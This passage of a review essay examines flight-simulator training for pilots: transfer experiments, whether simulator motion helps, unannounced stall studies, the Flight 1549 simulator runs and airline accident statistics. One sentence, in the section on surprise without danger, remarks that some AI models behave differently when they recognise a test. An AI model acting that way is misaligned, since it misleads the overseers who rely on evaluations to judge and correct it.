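Their main example is a trainer for refuelling the B-52 bomber in flight. It had a detailed cockpit, a moving platform and a very good visual display for the early 1980s. At first every pilot received a fixed number of sessions, either five or seven. Whether pilots did well or badly in the trainer, they then did the same in the aircraft, so the sessions had taught them almost nothing. Robert Nullmeyer, who ran the study, then let each pilot continue until he could hold contact with the tanker for three minutes without error. After this change, copilots training to become aircraft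 commanders needed 40 per cent fewer flights to reach the standard.

The trainer had not changed, so its realism could not explain the improvement. But slower pilots presumably got more practice under the new scheme, so the improvement could have come from the extra sessions, the fixed standard, or both. The reviewers also relied on Nullmeyer's own recollection for the details. Airlines similarly choose between giving pilots a fixed number of simulator hours and training them until they are proficient.

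Very simple equipment can also help beginners. In *Effectiveness of Computer-Based Flight Simulation*, Lombardo used the game Microsoft Flight Simulator, with a set of aircraft-style controls, to teach people with no flying experience a basic pattern on instruments. They then flew the same pattern in a Link trainer, which stood in for an aircraft. After 0.63 hours with the game, they needed an average of 0.44 hours in the Link trainer, compared with 0.68 hours for a control group that started there. The ratio is (0.68 − 0.44) / 0.63, or 0.38, so an hour with the game saved about 23 minutes in the Link trainer.

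Lombardo excluded five members of the control group whose flying kept getting worse, most of them after about an hour. Including them would have raised the control group's average and made the game look more useful. But Lombardo tested only one elementary skill, and only its transfer to another ground trainer.

Stewart and colleagues added that true negative transfer, in which practice makes later performance worse, is rare outside the laboratory. They thought users of a properly tested simulator from a reputable manufacturer need not worry about it. However, investigators of the 2001 crash of American Airlines Flight 587 suspected that a simulator exercise had encouraged a harmful response.

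Buyers pay a lot for realism even though it is an uncertain guide to training value, and Stewart and colleagues blame how organisations acquire simulators. Organisations usually buy a device before anyone has measured how well it trains pilots, and the experts who specify it tend to know more about flying the aircraft than about teaching. Manufacturers have little reason to pay for experiments. When researchers test a device after delivery, they have to work around its normal schedule, and the result applies only to that device and course.

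### Whether a simulator has to move

Level C and D simulators must move in all six degrees of freedom, and researchers have argued for decades about whether that movement improves training. The theoretical case depends on what makes the aircraft move. When a pilot begins a turn, the sensation only confirms what the pilot has just done, and the instruments show the same thing. When a gust or an engine failure pushes the aircraft off course, the pilot first has to notice, and the inner ear may give an earlier warning than the eyes because it detects a sudden force wherever the pilot is looking.

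Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman, in *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation* (2011), accept this distinction but point out that the inner ear is also unreliable. It stops responding to a steady force, so a pilot in cloud can feel level during a long turn, and may then make the turn worse by trying to correct it. Instructors teach pilots to ignore such sensations and trust the instruments. A training simulator cannot sustain these forces, so it cannot teach pilots to resist the illusion.

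A wide outside view can also make people feel they are moving. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment in which airline pilots landing a simulator in good visibility reported feeling motion more than 70 per cent of the time when there was none. Vaden (2002), in *The Effect of Simulator Platform Motion on Pilot Training Transfer*, describes a 1975 study in which a simulator often banked the wrong way when the trainee turned. None of the trainees noticed, even when the researchers asked them about it directly.

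#### Reviews of the early experiments

Two early attempts to combine the research reached opposite conclusions about motion. In 1987 Pfeiffer and Horey compared 45 studies and found that simulators with motion saved more flying time than those without it. But they did not adjust for differences in the amount of training, and they gave small studies the same weight as large ones. The Navy reviewers used only experiments that compared motion directly with no motion. The five they found suggested, taken together, that motion slightly harmed training. Vaden noticed that this result came largely from one study, whose researchers had not reported that motion did substantial harm.

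Vaden's own analysis, published with Steven Hall in 2005, combined seven experiments and found a small benefit from training with motion. The effect size, d, was 0.16, where d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average pilot trained with motion would outperform about 56 per cent of the pilots trained without it. The effect was not statistically significant, and Vaden warned that the studies were few and had weaknesses.

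Most of the experiments were far too small to be conclusive. Researchers would need about 600 pilots in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.16, but the Air Force groups usually had eight or twelve. None of the six Air Force experiments found a benefit from motion, which makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

In 2012 de Winter, Dodou and Mulder published a larger meta-analysis, based on 24 studies of aeroplanes and helicopters. They separated the results by the pilots' experience, the task and the kind of test. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues reported these effect sizes from the version that was about to be published:

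| Experiments included | Effect of motion (d) |
|---|---|
| Experienced pilots | −0.01 |
| Manoeuvring an aeroplane | 0.07 |
| Correcting disturbances in an aeroplane | 0.84 |
| Flying a helicopter | 0.86 |
| Final test in a real aircraft | 0.10 |
| Final test in a simulator with the same motion as in training | 1.19 |

The results fit the theory about disturbances. Motion had a large effect when trainees had to correct for outside forces or fly a helicopter, which is less stable than an aeroplane, and almost none when they manoeuvred an aeroplane. According to AVweb's *Simulator Training*, de Winter and colleagues concluded that motion seems important for people who have never flown when they learn to correct for disturbances or fly a helicopter, but not for experts learning to manoeuvre an aeroplane. They also warned that airline pilots now fly mostly with automation, so even experts may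 have little practice correcting disturbances by hand.

The last two rows of the table are harder to interpret. Motion appeared to help greatly when pilots took the final test in the simulator they had trained in, but hardly at all when they took it in an aircraft. Pilots may have learned to use the movements of that particular simulator. But the two sets of experiments also involved different tasks and pilots, and the equipment changed considerably over four decades. The comparison is a good reason to distrust large benefits found only in simulators, but it cannot show exactly how much of the benefit disappears in the air.

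#### The FAA and NASA trials

The FAA and the Volpe Center, a government transport research centre, ran four quasi-transfer trials with airline equipment. They chose tasks that experts thought most likely to need motion, such as continuing a take-off after an engine failure and landing with a failed engine in shifting winds. In the first three trials, one group trained in a full flight simulator with the motion on and the other in the same simulator with it off. Both groups then took the test with the motion on. The researchers did not tell the pilots what they were studying, and few pilots noticed when the motion was off.

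The first trial tested regional airline captains in a turboprop simulator and found no benefit from motion that would matter in service. The simulator reproduced sideways acceleration weakly, but a later check found that nine other approved simulators were similar. For the second trial, NASA engineers improved the sideways motion of a Boeing 747 simulator. Pilots who trained with motion reacted to an engine failure about 0.3 seconds sooner during training. This difference disappeared in the final test because the pilots who had trained without motion used it as soon as they had it. On the approach with one of the four engines failed, the pilots who trained without motion kept closer to the correct heading and path, and they still did in the final test.

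The third trial tested new pilots in a Boeing 717 simulator, and the results were again mixed. Pilots who had trained with motion controlled their speed slightly better after an engine failure. The fourth trial compared training in a full flight simulator with training in a fixed cockpit in which only the seats moved up and down and the floor vibrated. In *Transfer of Training from a Full-Flight Simulator*, Sparko, Bürki-Cohen and Go analysed 20 pilots from each group, all with fewer than 500 flying hours. The groups differed during training, but the differences mostly disappeared when both flew the full flight simulator.

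The trials were better controlled than most earlier work, and the final test should have favoured the groups that had trained with motion. Those groups gained no clear advantage, which is strong evidence that pilots do not need a moving platform to learn these tasks. The small differences are less informative, because the researchers recorded nearly 80 measures and about four would pass the usual test of significance by chance even if motion made no difference. People who had run the trials also wrote the main review of them.

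Zaal, Schroeder and Chung's later study, *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator*, found that motion could help with one important task. They used a NASA simulator that moves about ten times as far as an ordinary training simulator. They trained 61 private and other non-airline pilots in four set-ups: no motion, the motion of a small platform, that of a large platform, and the simulator's full motion. Every pilot then took the same test with full motion.

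When recovering from a stall at high altitude, pilots who had trained with no motion or only the small platform's motion typically set off the stall warning again, unlike those who had trained with more motion. But after an engine failure on take-off, pilots trained without motion pressed the rudder pedal sooner, after an average of 1.58 seconds, compared with 2.05 seconds for those trained with full motion. Zaal and colleagues suggest that the pilots trained without motion had learned to make better use of what they could see.

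Almost every pilot mastered the stall exercise during training, but only about half mastered the engine failure, so the stall result is probably more reliable. It also concerns a task that US airlines must now teach in a simulator. But none of the pilots had flown an airliner, and each took the test only once. In the stall test, the only statistically significant difference between individual groups was between pilots trained with the small platform's motion and those trained with the large platform's.

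#### The case for keeping motion

Zaal and colleagues give three reasons why regulators still require motion: pilots accept a moving simulator more readily, they prefer it, and nobody knows exactly which sensations matter, so regulators want simulators to reproduce as many as possible. This caution is reasonable where a mistake could kill people, but the Regional Airline Association told the FAA in 2008 that a moving platform adds 25 per cent to the price of renting a simulator. If a small airline gives its pilots less practice as a result, the requirement could make them less safe.

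The Air Line Pilots Association made a stronger argument in 2007: pilots who train without motion adapt to its absence, so a good performance may prove only that they are adaptable. This is largely not a problem for training, because the pilots in the FAA and Volpe trials readapted as soon as the motion returned. The argument is more persuasive for examinations. In the second trial, before the Boeing 747 pilots had any training in the simulator, those with motion reacted to the engine failure 0.4 seconds sooner and kept the nose steadier. A check without motion might therefore slightly underrate a pilot who is used to feeling the aircraft move.

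Some regulators have accepted less motion. By 2010 at least ten national authorities allowed experienced pilots to do recurrent training in a fixed simulator with moving seats, and five also allowed checks. Others want better motion. De Winter and colleagues cited experiments in which weakened or badly delayed motion harmed later performance. The aviation journalist David Learmount argues in *Simulated reality* that simulator motion makes pilots over-control in crosswind landings, which would matter most to newcomers who have never landed the real aircraft. This is his opinion as an experienced observer, and he gives no measurements.

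Simulator motion has more support in helicopter training. Vaden cites a 1983 Navy experiment in which motion significantly helped trainees learn to depart from a hover. Virtual-reality helicopter trainers now use headsets with a small moving platform or no moving platform. *Beyond Full Flight Simulators* (2025) lists limited motion as a key concern in the shift to these trainers. Englebert and Tillema report that the people who adjust small platforms still rely largely on subjective judgement.

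### Emergencies that researchers cannot test in the air

Zaal and colleagues found no true transfer experiment that had used a commercial airliner. Such an experiment would be expensive, disruptive to an airline's training and possibly dangerous. It would also lack an obvious control group, because no regulator would let an airline put untrained pilots into service. In the first phase of the programme that led to the fourth FAA and Volpe trial, six pilots went from fixed devices to a real turboprop airliner, and they and their instructors described the change as seamless. But the researchers collected only their opinions and had no comparison group.

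Danger also limits the tasks that researchers can test in any aircraft. They have measured ordinary manoeuvres, instrument flying, aerobatics and bombing in the air, but have studied violent winds near the ground and engine failures on take-off in poor visibility almost entirely in simulators. This weakens the conclusion that simulator motion makes no difference in a real aircraft, because motion should help an aeroplane pilot most in correcting for sudden disturbances, and researchers cannot safely create the most severe disturbances in flight.

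The case for practising emergencies in a simulator therefore combines several kinds of evidence. Pilots get better at handling an engine failure in the simulator, engineers check that the simulator responds to one much as the aircraft does, and experiments in real aircraft show that many ordinary skills carry over. No experiment has compared how trained and untrained airline crews handle a real failure. The F-4E pilots also improved in the simulator, so improvement there doesn't guarantee better performance in the aircraft. But an engine failure has a set procedure, which makes it more like the basic tasks that transferred well than like air combat.

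These tests also differ from a real emergency in timing. In the fourth FAA and Volpe trial, pilots practised each set of failures three times in a row and usually took the test the next day. In the NASA study, some pilots began to fly low shortly before a gust they knew would push them up. An airline crew may face an engine failure months after last practising one, and will not know it is coming.

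## Experiments on pilots who do not expect the emergency

Pilots know roughly what a proficiency check will contain, so a good result may overstate how well they would handle the same failure on an ordinary flight. Researchers have tested this in simulators by giving pilots emergencies they did not expect. In the better-designed studies, the same pilots faced the same emergency with and without warning.

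An unexpected emergency can provoke surprise, startle or both. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) describes surprise as a mismatch between new information and what a person expected. Startle is a more physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. A slow fuel leak might surprise a crew without startling anyone, while a clap of thunder can startle pilots who knew they were near a storm.

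Surprise should matter because pilots interpret their instruments according to what they think is happening. In *Keep Calm and Reframe* (2022), Landman and three of the same colleagues explain that a pilot's understanding of the situation, which they call a frame, directs attention and brings the right responses to mind. When new information does not fit the frame, the pilot has to find another one before the right procedure comes to mind, and stress makes this harder. According to research for EASA, pilots may then abandon a well-learned procedure and do the first thing they think of.

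### The same stall with and without warning

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 Boeing 747 pilots familiar emergencies in both expected and unexpected form. According to Landman and colleagues' summary of the results, when the event was unexpected, pilots responded more slowly and had substantial difficulty applying procedures they had learned. Casner and colleagues did not report checking whether the unexpected events had surprised the pilots. If some pilots had guessed what was coming, the experiment would have understated the effect of surprise.

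Landman and colleagues ran an experiment with 20 airline pilots who had flown almost 7,000 hours each on average. An instructor briefed the pilots on the FAA's stall recovery procedure and had them practise eight recoveries in a moving simulator at TNO, a Dutch research institute. Each pilot then flew the same stall twice, once announced and once not, and the researchers varied which came first. Both times, a tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator trimmed the nose upwards.

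For the announced stall, the researchers told pilots that they would stall when they crossed a landmark. For the unannounced one, they misled the pilots by saying that the second half of the session would be about spatial disorientation and by including questions about it in the preliminary questionnaire. The pilots therefore expected to begin a climb at the landmark and report how it felt. About five seconds before they reached it, the researchers asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale placed low in the cockpit, and started the stall while the pilots were looking down at it.

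The researchers then checked the simulator's records against four criteria taken from the FAA procedure:

| Criterion | Pilots who met it, announced (of 20) | Pilots who met it, unannounced (of 20) | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 | 25 |
| Start the recovery by lowering the nose | 16 | 6 | 50 |
| Lower the nose enough, and for long enough, to prevent further stall warnings | 10 | 5 | 25 |
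| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 | 3 | 30 |

Of the 20 pilots, 14 met fewer criteria in the unannounced stall than in the announced one, and six met the same number. One pilot who met all four criteria in the announced stall pushed the nose down in the unannounced one, but at the same time applied full roll control against a dropping wing. The procedure is to lower the nose before levelling the wings, because roll control works poorly until the wing recovers from the stall. Several surprised pilots started a rocking motion by trying to level the wings too early.

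The comparison is strong because each pilot served as his own control and the deception worked, raising average surprise from 1.4 to 8.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. But the pilots were also looking away when the unannounced stall began, a distraction several of them called realistic, so the experiment tested surprise and distraction together. They started to respond after 4.1 seconds, compared with 2.0 when warned, and some of that delay must be time spent looking up. By then the stall had developed further, which may have made the correct order of actions harder to follow.

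All 20 pilots recovered, and they lost on average only 185 feet more in the unannounced stall than in the announced one. Half of them also failed to keep the nose down properly in the announced stall, which suggests that the short practice session had not made them proficient. Landman and colleagues accept that fully trained pilots might be less vulnerable to surprise. The result is still a problem for proficiency checks, because an examiner who watched only the announced stall would have passed 16 of the 20 pilots on the most basic step of the recovery. Ten of those 16 failed that step in the unannounced stall, a few minutes earlier or later.

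### A stall during a routine approach

*An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* (Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 2014) compared stall models and included an unannounced stall. The FAA later cited the study in support of its 2016 rule on stall training devices. The researchers tested 45 current pilots from nine airlines in the FAA's Level D Boeing 737 simulator. All the pilots first heard a briefing on the new recovery procedure, in which pilots lower the nose until the stall warning stops, then level the wings, then add thrust as needed. This procedure had replaced an older technique in which pilots added thrust and tried to lose as little height as possible.

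The researchers then told each pilot to fly an approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington to get used to the simulator, and to expect to break off the landing by hand near the end. At 2,100 feet, a tailwind built to 74 knots over five seconds. The researchers made it this violent because pilots would otherwise have noticed the falling speed and recovered before the aircraft fully stalled. Afterwards, all 45 pilots agreed that the event had surprised them, and 37 strongly agreed.

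All 45 pilots recovered, but only 10 followed the whole procedure. Nineteen held the nose down until the warning stopped, 20 waited to correct the roll until they had lowered the nose, and 23 stayed off the rudder pedals while the warning was active. The researchers marked strictly, counting any error as a failure.

The difference between a good and a bad recovery could be large. One pilot who kept pushing the nose down lost 610 feet and never banked more than 15 degrees. Another pilot from the same airline, flying the same stall model, applied full thrust and raised the nose. His aircraft banked to 73 degrees and lost 1,700 feet, in an exercise that began only about 1,950 feet above the ground. During the recovery he said "get the nose down, get the nose down" but failed to do it. He said later that he had known what to do but could not make himself do it.

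Landman and colleagues point out that Schroeder and colleagues had no control condition in which pilots flew the same stall with a warning. The pilots had heard about the new procedure only that day and had not yet practised it in the simulator, and many had spent years learning the old one. In the training that followed, many were not proficient on their first attempt at an announced stall either. By the final check, after practice with an instructor, the average pilot earned one of the top two grades. The result of ten out of 45 therefore reflects old habits and lack of practice as well as surprise, and these data are not enough to separate their effects. The pilot who was giving himself the correct instruction is better evidence of the effect of surprise, because lack of knowledge cannot explain what he did.

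### How much the stall model mattered

The experiment mainly tested how accurately a simulator has to reproduce a stall. The model supplied with the FAA's simulator pitched realistically but did not roll. The researchers compared it with three others. The first was a copy with random rolling added. The second, a "representative" model, was built without flight data, from calculations, wind-tunnel measurements from similar aircraft, and the opinion of a test pilot who had often stalled the real aircraft. The third was a "specific" model that Boeing had built from flight tests of hundreds of stalls.

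Nine test pilots flew all four models without knowing which was which, and rated 13 statements about how each compared with the aircraft. Their ratings differed significantly between the models on only one statement, about whether the aircraft rolled enough to need a large correction. Even those ratings were erratic, and the original model received some of the highest scores for rolling although it did not roll at all. Some test pilots gave a model the lowest possible score for whether it could teach stall recovery, while others rated the same model six out of seven. One thought that exaggerated rolling would train pilots badly, while another liked the model that challenged him most.

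This is weak evidence that the models were equally good. With nine pilots who disagreed so widely, the experiment could have missed a substantial difference. The test pilots agreed more about the buffet, which most found too weak even though the researchers had strengthened it.

The airline pilots trained in three groups of 15, each on a different model (original, representative or specific), and then all took a check on the specific one. The groups did not differ significantly in the instructor's grades or in how often they stalled again during recovery. At low altitude, average recovery times differed by 2.8 seconds between the representative and specific groups. Schroeder and colleagues concluded that a model built without flight data was a practical substitute where no such data existed, and that any of the models would give pilots some valuable training.

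But the choice of model did affect how well pilots appeared to do in the unannounced stall. Those who flew the original, gentler model banked less and lost less height than those who flew Boeing's. A simulator that is too gentle may therefore teach the recovery almost as well as a better one, yet make pilots tested in it look more capable than they are. Schroeder and colleagues also thought the more demanding models were more likely to reveal a weak pilot, whom an experiment based on group averages can easily miss.

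### The simulated returns of Flight 1549

The case of US Airways Flight 1549 shows how foreknowledge can change a simulator result even when the pilots are highly skilled. In January 2009 the flight, an Airbus A320, struck a flock of Canada geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The crew ditched in the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) closed its investigation in May 2010.

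Investigators wanted to know whether the aircraft could have glided back to a runway. In April 2009 they took a group of pilots to the Airbus training centre in Toulouse and set up an engineering simulator with the accident's weather, weight and flight path. According to the NTSB accident report, they briefed the pilots fully and started most of the runs just before the engines failed. They discarded five of the 20 runs because of poor data or simulator faults.

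In the 15 usable runs the pilots turned towards an airport as soon as they lost thrust, and eight of the runs ended in a successful landing. Five of seven attempts to reach LaGuardia's runway 13 succeeded, as did two of six for runway 22 and one of two for Teterboro in New Jersey. The real crew first had to recognise what had happened and decide what to do. To allow for that time, the investigators had one pilot wait 35 seconds before turning back to runway 13, and that attempt failed.

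Eight of the 15 simulated attempts succeeded, but the pilots knew what was about to happen and had already decided what to do. The NTSB noted that their immediate turns did not reflect the time a crew needs to recognise a bird strike and choose a course of action. The 53 per cent success rate is therefore not enough to conclude that the captain should have tried. Seven attempts failed even though the pilots had been briefed, and a failed attempt over New York could also have killed people on the ground. A single delayed run is too little to show exactly how much each second of delay reduced the chance of success.

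Knowing about the emergency in advance helped the pilots much less with the ditching itself. Airbus had certified the aircraft for ditching on the assumption that it would meet the water on a path about half a degree below the horizontal. The pilots in Toulouse attempted this in 12 usable runs, starting 1,500 feet above the river. In 11 of them, the aircraft came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees, and the real aircraft had touched down at 3.4 degrees. Only an Airbus test pilot did better, by levelling off just above the water at high speed, which is an unusual technique. The simulator runs showed that the design relied on an assumption that competent, well-prepared pilots generally could not meet.

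The accident also provides a little evidence that recent training helps in a real emergency. The first officer said he recognised at once which checklist the failure required, because he had just finished his training. However, Airbus had written that checklist for engine failures above 20,000 feet, and the crew had time for only the first part.

### Practising a stall at the pilot's own pace

If announced exercises give too favourable a picture, they might also teach the wrong habit. To practise recovery from a full stall, pilots often have to slow the aircraft deliberately and fly on through the warnings, although on an airline flight they must react to the first one. Some instructors worry that this trains pilots to ignore alarms. Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested the concern in *Does Deliberately Going Beyond Alarms in Stall Recovery Exercises Lead to Negative Training?*

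Forty airline pilots practised stall recovery in two matched groups. Pilots in one group flew into each stall themselves, closing the throttle and waiting for the warnings to build up before they recovered. Pilots in the other group sat in a paused simulator, where they could study the instruments, and had to recover as soon as the instructor restarted it. Both groups practised at three stages of stall severity and at two altitudes. Afterwards, while the pilots were busy changing an autopilot setting during a climb, a gust put the aircraft into an unannounced stall.

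The pilots who had practised flying through alarms were no slower to react. They lowered the nose after an average of 2.36 seconds, and the other group after 2.49. But they felt under much more time pressure than they had in an announced stall before the training. Their average rating rose from 47 to 66 out of 100, while the other group's stayed at about 52. The pilots who had practised with alarms also pushed the nose down somewhat less forcefully. This could mean that they were in better control, or that they hesitated because they had never practised an immediate response.

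Flying into the stall seemed to help pilots recognise one. In a separate test, the researchers showed all the pilots six situations and asked which were stalls. Four of the 20 pilots who had started from a paused simulator mistook the shaking caused by excessive speed for a stall, and nobody in the other group did. This mistake is dangerous because the correct response to a stall makes the aircraft go faster. However, the overall advantage in this test for pilots who had flown into the stall was not quite statistically significant. Landman and colleagues also call the study exploratory, because they examined many measures without correcting for the number of comparisons.

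They recommend using both methods. Pilots should fly into some stalls themselves to learn the signs, and should also take over an aircraft that is already in trouble, without knowing what they will find. *Negative transfer of training*, a longer report on the experiment published by the FAA, warns that pilots who practise only stalls that they start when they are ready may find a real one more hurried than they are used to, because they cannot choose when it begins.

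### Surprise without danger

In all these experiments the pilots knew they could not be hurt. In the 2017 study, average anxiety was not significantly higher in the unannounced stall than in the announced one, and heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute in both. Landman and colleagues later said this was probably because the simulator was safe. They also thought their unannounced stall was probably much less surprising than a similar event in flight, because a pilot in an experiment expects something to happen. Some AI models likewise behave differently when they recognise a test.

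Because these studies leave out fear, they probably understate how much performance falls in a real emergency. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. In the study, 26 professional pilots flew eight short flights in a simulated light twin-engined aircraft. Two flights were normal, and the events in the others included a lightning strike, an engine failure, a false stall alarm and heavy cargo that broke loose with a bang and pitched the nose up.

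While flying, the pilots heard numbers through their headsets and had to press a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. Their speed at this task indicated how much attention they had to spare. Pilots who reported being more startled responded more slowly. Chen and colleagues found no significant link between surprise and response speed, although they had expected one.

This result may not conflict with the earlier experiments, in which surprised pilots performed worse, because the button task measured spare attention, while the stall experiments measured whether pilots chose the right actions in the right order. A pilot can process numbers quickly while acting on a mistaken idea of what the aircraft is doing. The pilots must also have been hard to surprise by the end of eight test flights in a row, and Chen and colleagues call for more realistic ways of inducing surprise.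 They note that previous research on startle had mixed results too, and that in some studies it did little harm or even improved performance under a heavy workload. The unannounced stalls in the earlier experiments were much more surprising than startling, so if Chen and colleagues' finding holds, those experiments omitted startle, the reaction that takes up more of a pilot's attention.

### Training with varied and unannounced failures

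Regulators in the United States and Europe now include startle and surprise in their framework for upset training. The best evidence for how to train pilots for them comes from a 2018 experiment that Landman and colleagues describe in their overview. Twenty airline pilots practised with engine and rudder failures in an unfamiliar light twin-engined aircraft. Ten knew beforehand what would fail and repeated each exercise in a fixed order. The other ten knew only that something would fail, and the type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing. Both groups flew for about half an hour.

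The final test combined the failures in a new way. At an unfamiliar airport, one engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. To land safely, the pilots had to realise that adding power on the good engine at low speed would roll the aircraft out of control. Nine of the ten pilots who had practised with variety landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the other group. Four pilots in that group lost control in the air.

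This is a very large difference, but the groups were small, and the pilots took the test straight after practice, so the experiment cannot show how long the benefit lasts. The successful pilots had practised in conditions that were both more varied and less predictable, and either change might have helped them.

Both groups also had to deal with a false airspeed reading, which was unrelated to what they had practised, and they did about equally well. Unpredictable practice had apparently taught pilots how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, well enough to use the knowledge in a situation they had not seen, but had not made them better at handling surprise in general. Airlines would therefore still have to choose carefully which failures to practise, because surprising crews with a few would not prepare them for every emergency.

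Letting pilots work out answers for themselves seems to have a similar benefit. Landman and colleagues trained 45 private and other non-airline pilots to handle autopilot failures. Some learned the solutions in advance, while others had to find them by experimenting before the instructor explained them. When both groups then faced new failures without warning, the pilots who had experimented found the solutions significantly faster.

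Researchers have also tried to teach pilots to manage their own reaction to a surprise. In one method, called COOL (calm down, observe, outline, lead), the pilot takes a deep breath, reads out the basic flight data, forms an idea of the problem and then acts on a plan. In a simulator experiment, pilots taught the method remembered to use it, and in some situations they made better decisions than pilots without it. But it added to their workload, and they sometimes went through the steps when something else was more urgent. The researchers have since worked on a shorter version, "aviate, breathe, check".

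Airline pilots already use a technique called the Reset Method to recover from startle and surprise. *Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 239 of them. The pilots felt that the method reduced stress and left them better prepared mentally. Some had not used it when they might have because they felt an urge to act quickly, and others found it hard to fit into the procedures for upsets and emergency landings. Vlaskamp and colleagues use the term "startle paradox" for the problem that such techniques are hardest to apply when they would help most. The survey recorded pilots' opinions of the method and did not measure how they flew, so it cannot establish that those who used it handled emergencies better.

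Unannounced failures are easier to add to practice than to an examination, because an examiner has to compare pilots fairly and a varied test may be harder for one pilot than for another. The unbriefed First Look in the US alternative programme comes closest to an unannounced examination, but pilots still know that they are in a simulator and being assessed. An airline could measure the effect of surprise on its own crews by copying the 2017 experiment and giving each pilot the same failure twice, once announced and once hidden in a routine flight.

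## What accident statistics show about simulator training

Researchers cannot observe airline crews in real emergencies, but accident records include flights that went badly wrong. These records support the claim that moving training from aircraft to simulators saved crews' lives. They are much less useful for judging how much simulators have improved passenger safety, because many other things changed over the same period and fatal accidents are now very rare.

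### The current fatal accident rate

According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), large airline jets made 33.1 million departures in 2025 and had three fatal accidents, or about one for every 11 million departures. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* and IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, give higher figures because they count different flights:

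| Organisation | What it counts | Flights in 2025 (millions) | Fatal accidents | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Jets above 27 tonnes, except those built in China or the former Soviet Union | 33.1 | 3 | 0.09 |
| ICAO | Scheduled flights by aeroplanes above 5.7 tonnes | 38 | 4 | 0.11 |
| IATA | Commercial flights by jets and turboprops of at least 5.7 tonnes | 38.7 | 8 | 0.21 |

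The year's worst accident, the crash of Air India Flight 171, killed 260 people. Boeing leaves it out because the official classification of its cause is still "unknown or undetermined". Four of the eight fatal accidents IATA counted involved turboprops, which Boeing does not count.

A single year's accident count is a poor guide to safety. IATA recorded one fatal accident in 2023, seven in 2024 and eight in 2025. If the risk stayed constant at an average of three fatal accidents a year, chance alone would still produce five or more in nearly one year in five, and none in one year in twenty.

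The improvement is clearer over longer periods. IATA calculates one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights for 2012 to 2016, and one per 5.6 million for 2021 to 2025. Boeing found that the fatal accident rate for large jets was 60 per cent lower in the past decade than in the one before, while departures rose by 22 per cent. The early jets of the 1950s and 1960s were far more dangerous. Their ten-year average was still 2.45 fatal accidents per million flights around 1980, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026).

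Six of the 31 fatal accidents in Boeing's figures for 2016 to 2025 were losses of control in flight, which stall and upset training is meant to prevent. Those six accounted for 428 of the 1,115 deaths on board, or 38 per cent.

For 2025, ICAO attributes nearly a third of fatal accidents in its high-risk categories to loss of control, while IATA recorded no loss-of-control accidents, for only the second time. However, IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) lists 279 of the year's 394 deaths on board under "other end state", a category used mainly when there is too little information to classify an accident. Some accidents in that category may turn out to have involved loss of control.

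### Crews killed while practising emergencies

On 30 March 1967, a Delta Air Lines DC-8 took off from New Orleans on a training flight with five crew members and an FAA observer aboard. The instructor simulated the failure of one engine during take-off, a second engine on the same wing about a minute later, and then the loss of rudder power. On the approach, he lowered the flaps fully, too early and without being asked. The extra drag slowed the aircraft, and the trainee captain raised the nose instead of adding thrust. When power came, it was only from the engines on the right wing, and the aircraft swung and rolled to the left. It crashed into houses and a motel, killing all six people aboard and 13 on the ground.

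The exercise left the crew very little margin for an ordinary mistake. Other training flights ended in similar ways. In 1966 an Air New Zealand captain accidentally put an engine into reverse thrust while trying to simulate its failure on take-off, and two of the five crew died. In 1969 a TWA Boeing 707 was flying on three engines to simulate an engine failure during a proficiency check when a hydraulic pipe broke and the rudder lost power. All five people aboard died.

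Condon's *Fly the Safe Skies And Thank Training* dates the start of a "revolution" in airline training to 1966, when accidents and high costs were making training in aircraft too expensive. In a 1972 letter to the FAA, the NTSB referred to several similar training accidents and recommended requiring simulators to reproduce realistically how an aircraft behaves beyond normal operation. Any simulator that could not do so would have to be modified or replaced. The FAA did not set detailed simulator standards for full stalls until 2016.

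No published count isolates training accidents worldwide before and after the change. The FAA's total of 67 US training accidents, six of them fatal, covers only 1962 to about 1980. Boeing groups training flights with test, ferry, positioning and demonstration flights. Together these had 122 accidents from 1959 to 2025, 42 of them fatal. Only one of the accidents happened in the last ten years, and nobody died in it.

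Passenger flights also became safer, so they make a useful comparison. About 14 per cent of all passenger-jet accidents since 1959 happened in the last decade. The same share of the training group's 122 accidents would be about 17, but the group had only one in that decade, a difference too large for chance to explain. The drop is consistent with training moving into simulators, although fewer or safer test and ferry flights may have contributed. The fatal accidents are weaker evidence, because the same method predicts only two in the last decade and there were none.

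Practising emergencies in a real aircraft remains dangerous. In March 2010, two AirNorth pilots took off from Darwin, Australia, in an otherwise empty 30-seat turboprop to practise an engine failure. The aircraft rolled left and dived into the ground, killing both of them, according to the Australian news site Crikey.

Airlines could also have prevented these deaths by dropping the exercises, but simulators let them keep practising emergencies, and practise worse ones, without risking a crew. Even if simulators had prevented every death on such flights from the beginning, total deaths would have been only slightly lower. Training, test and similar flights together account for 256 deaths in Boeing's records since 1959, including people on the ground, which is less than 1 per cent of the total. The much larger fall in passenger deaths must have other causes, which may include better-trained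 crews.

### Other explanations for the decline

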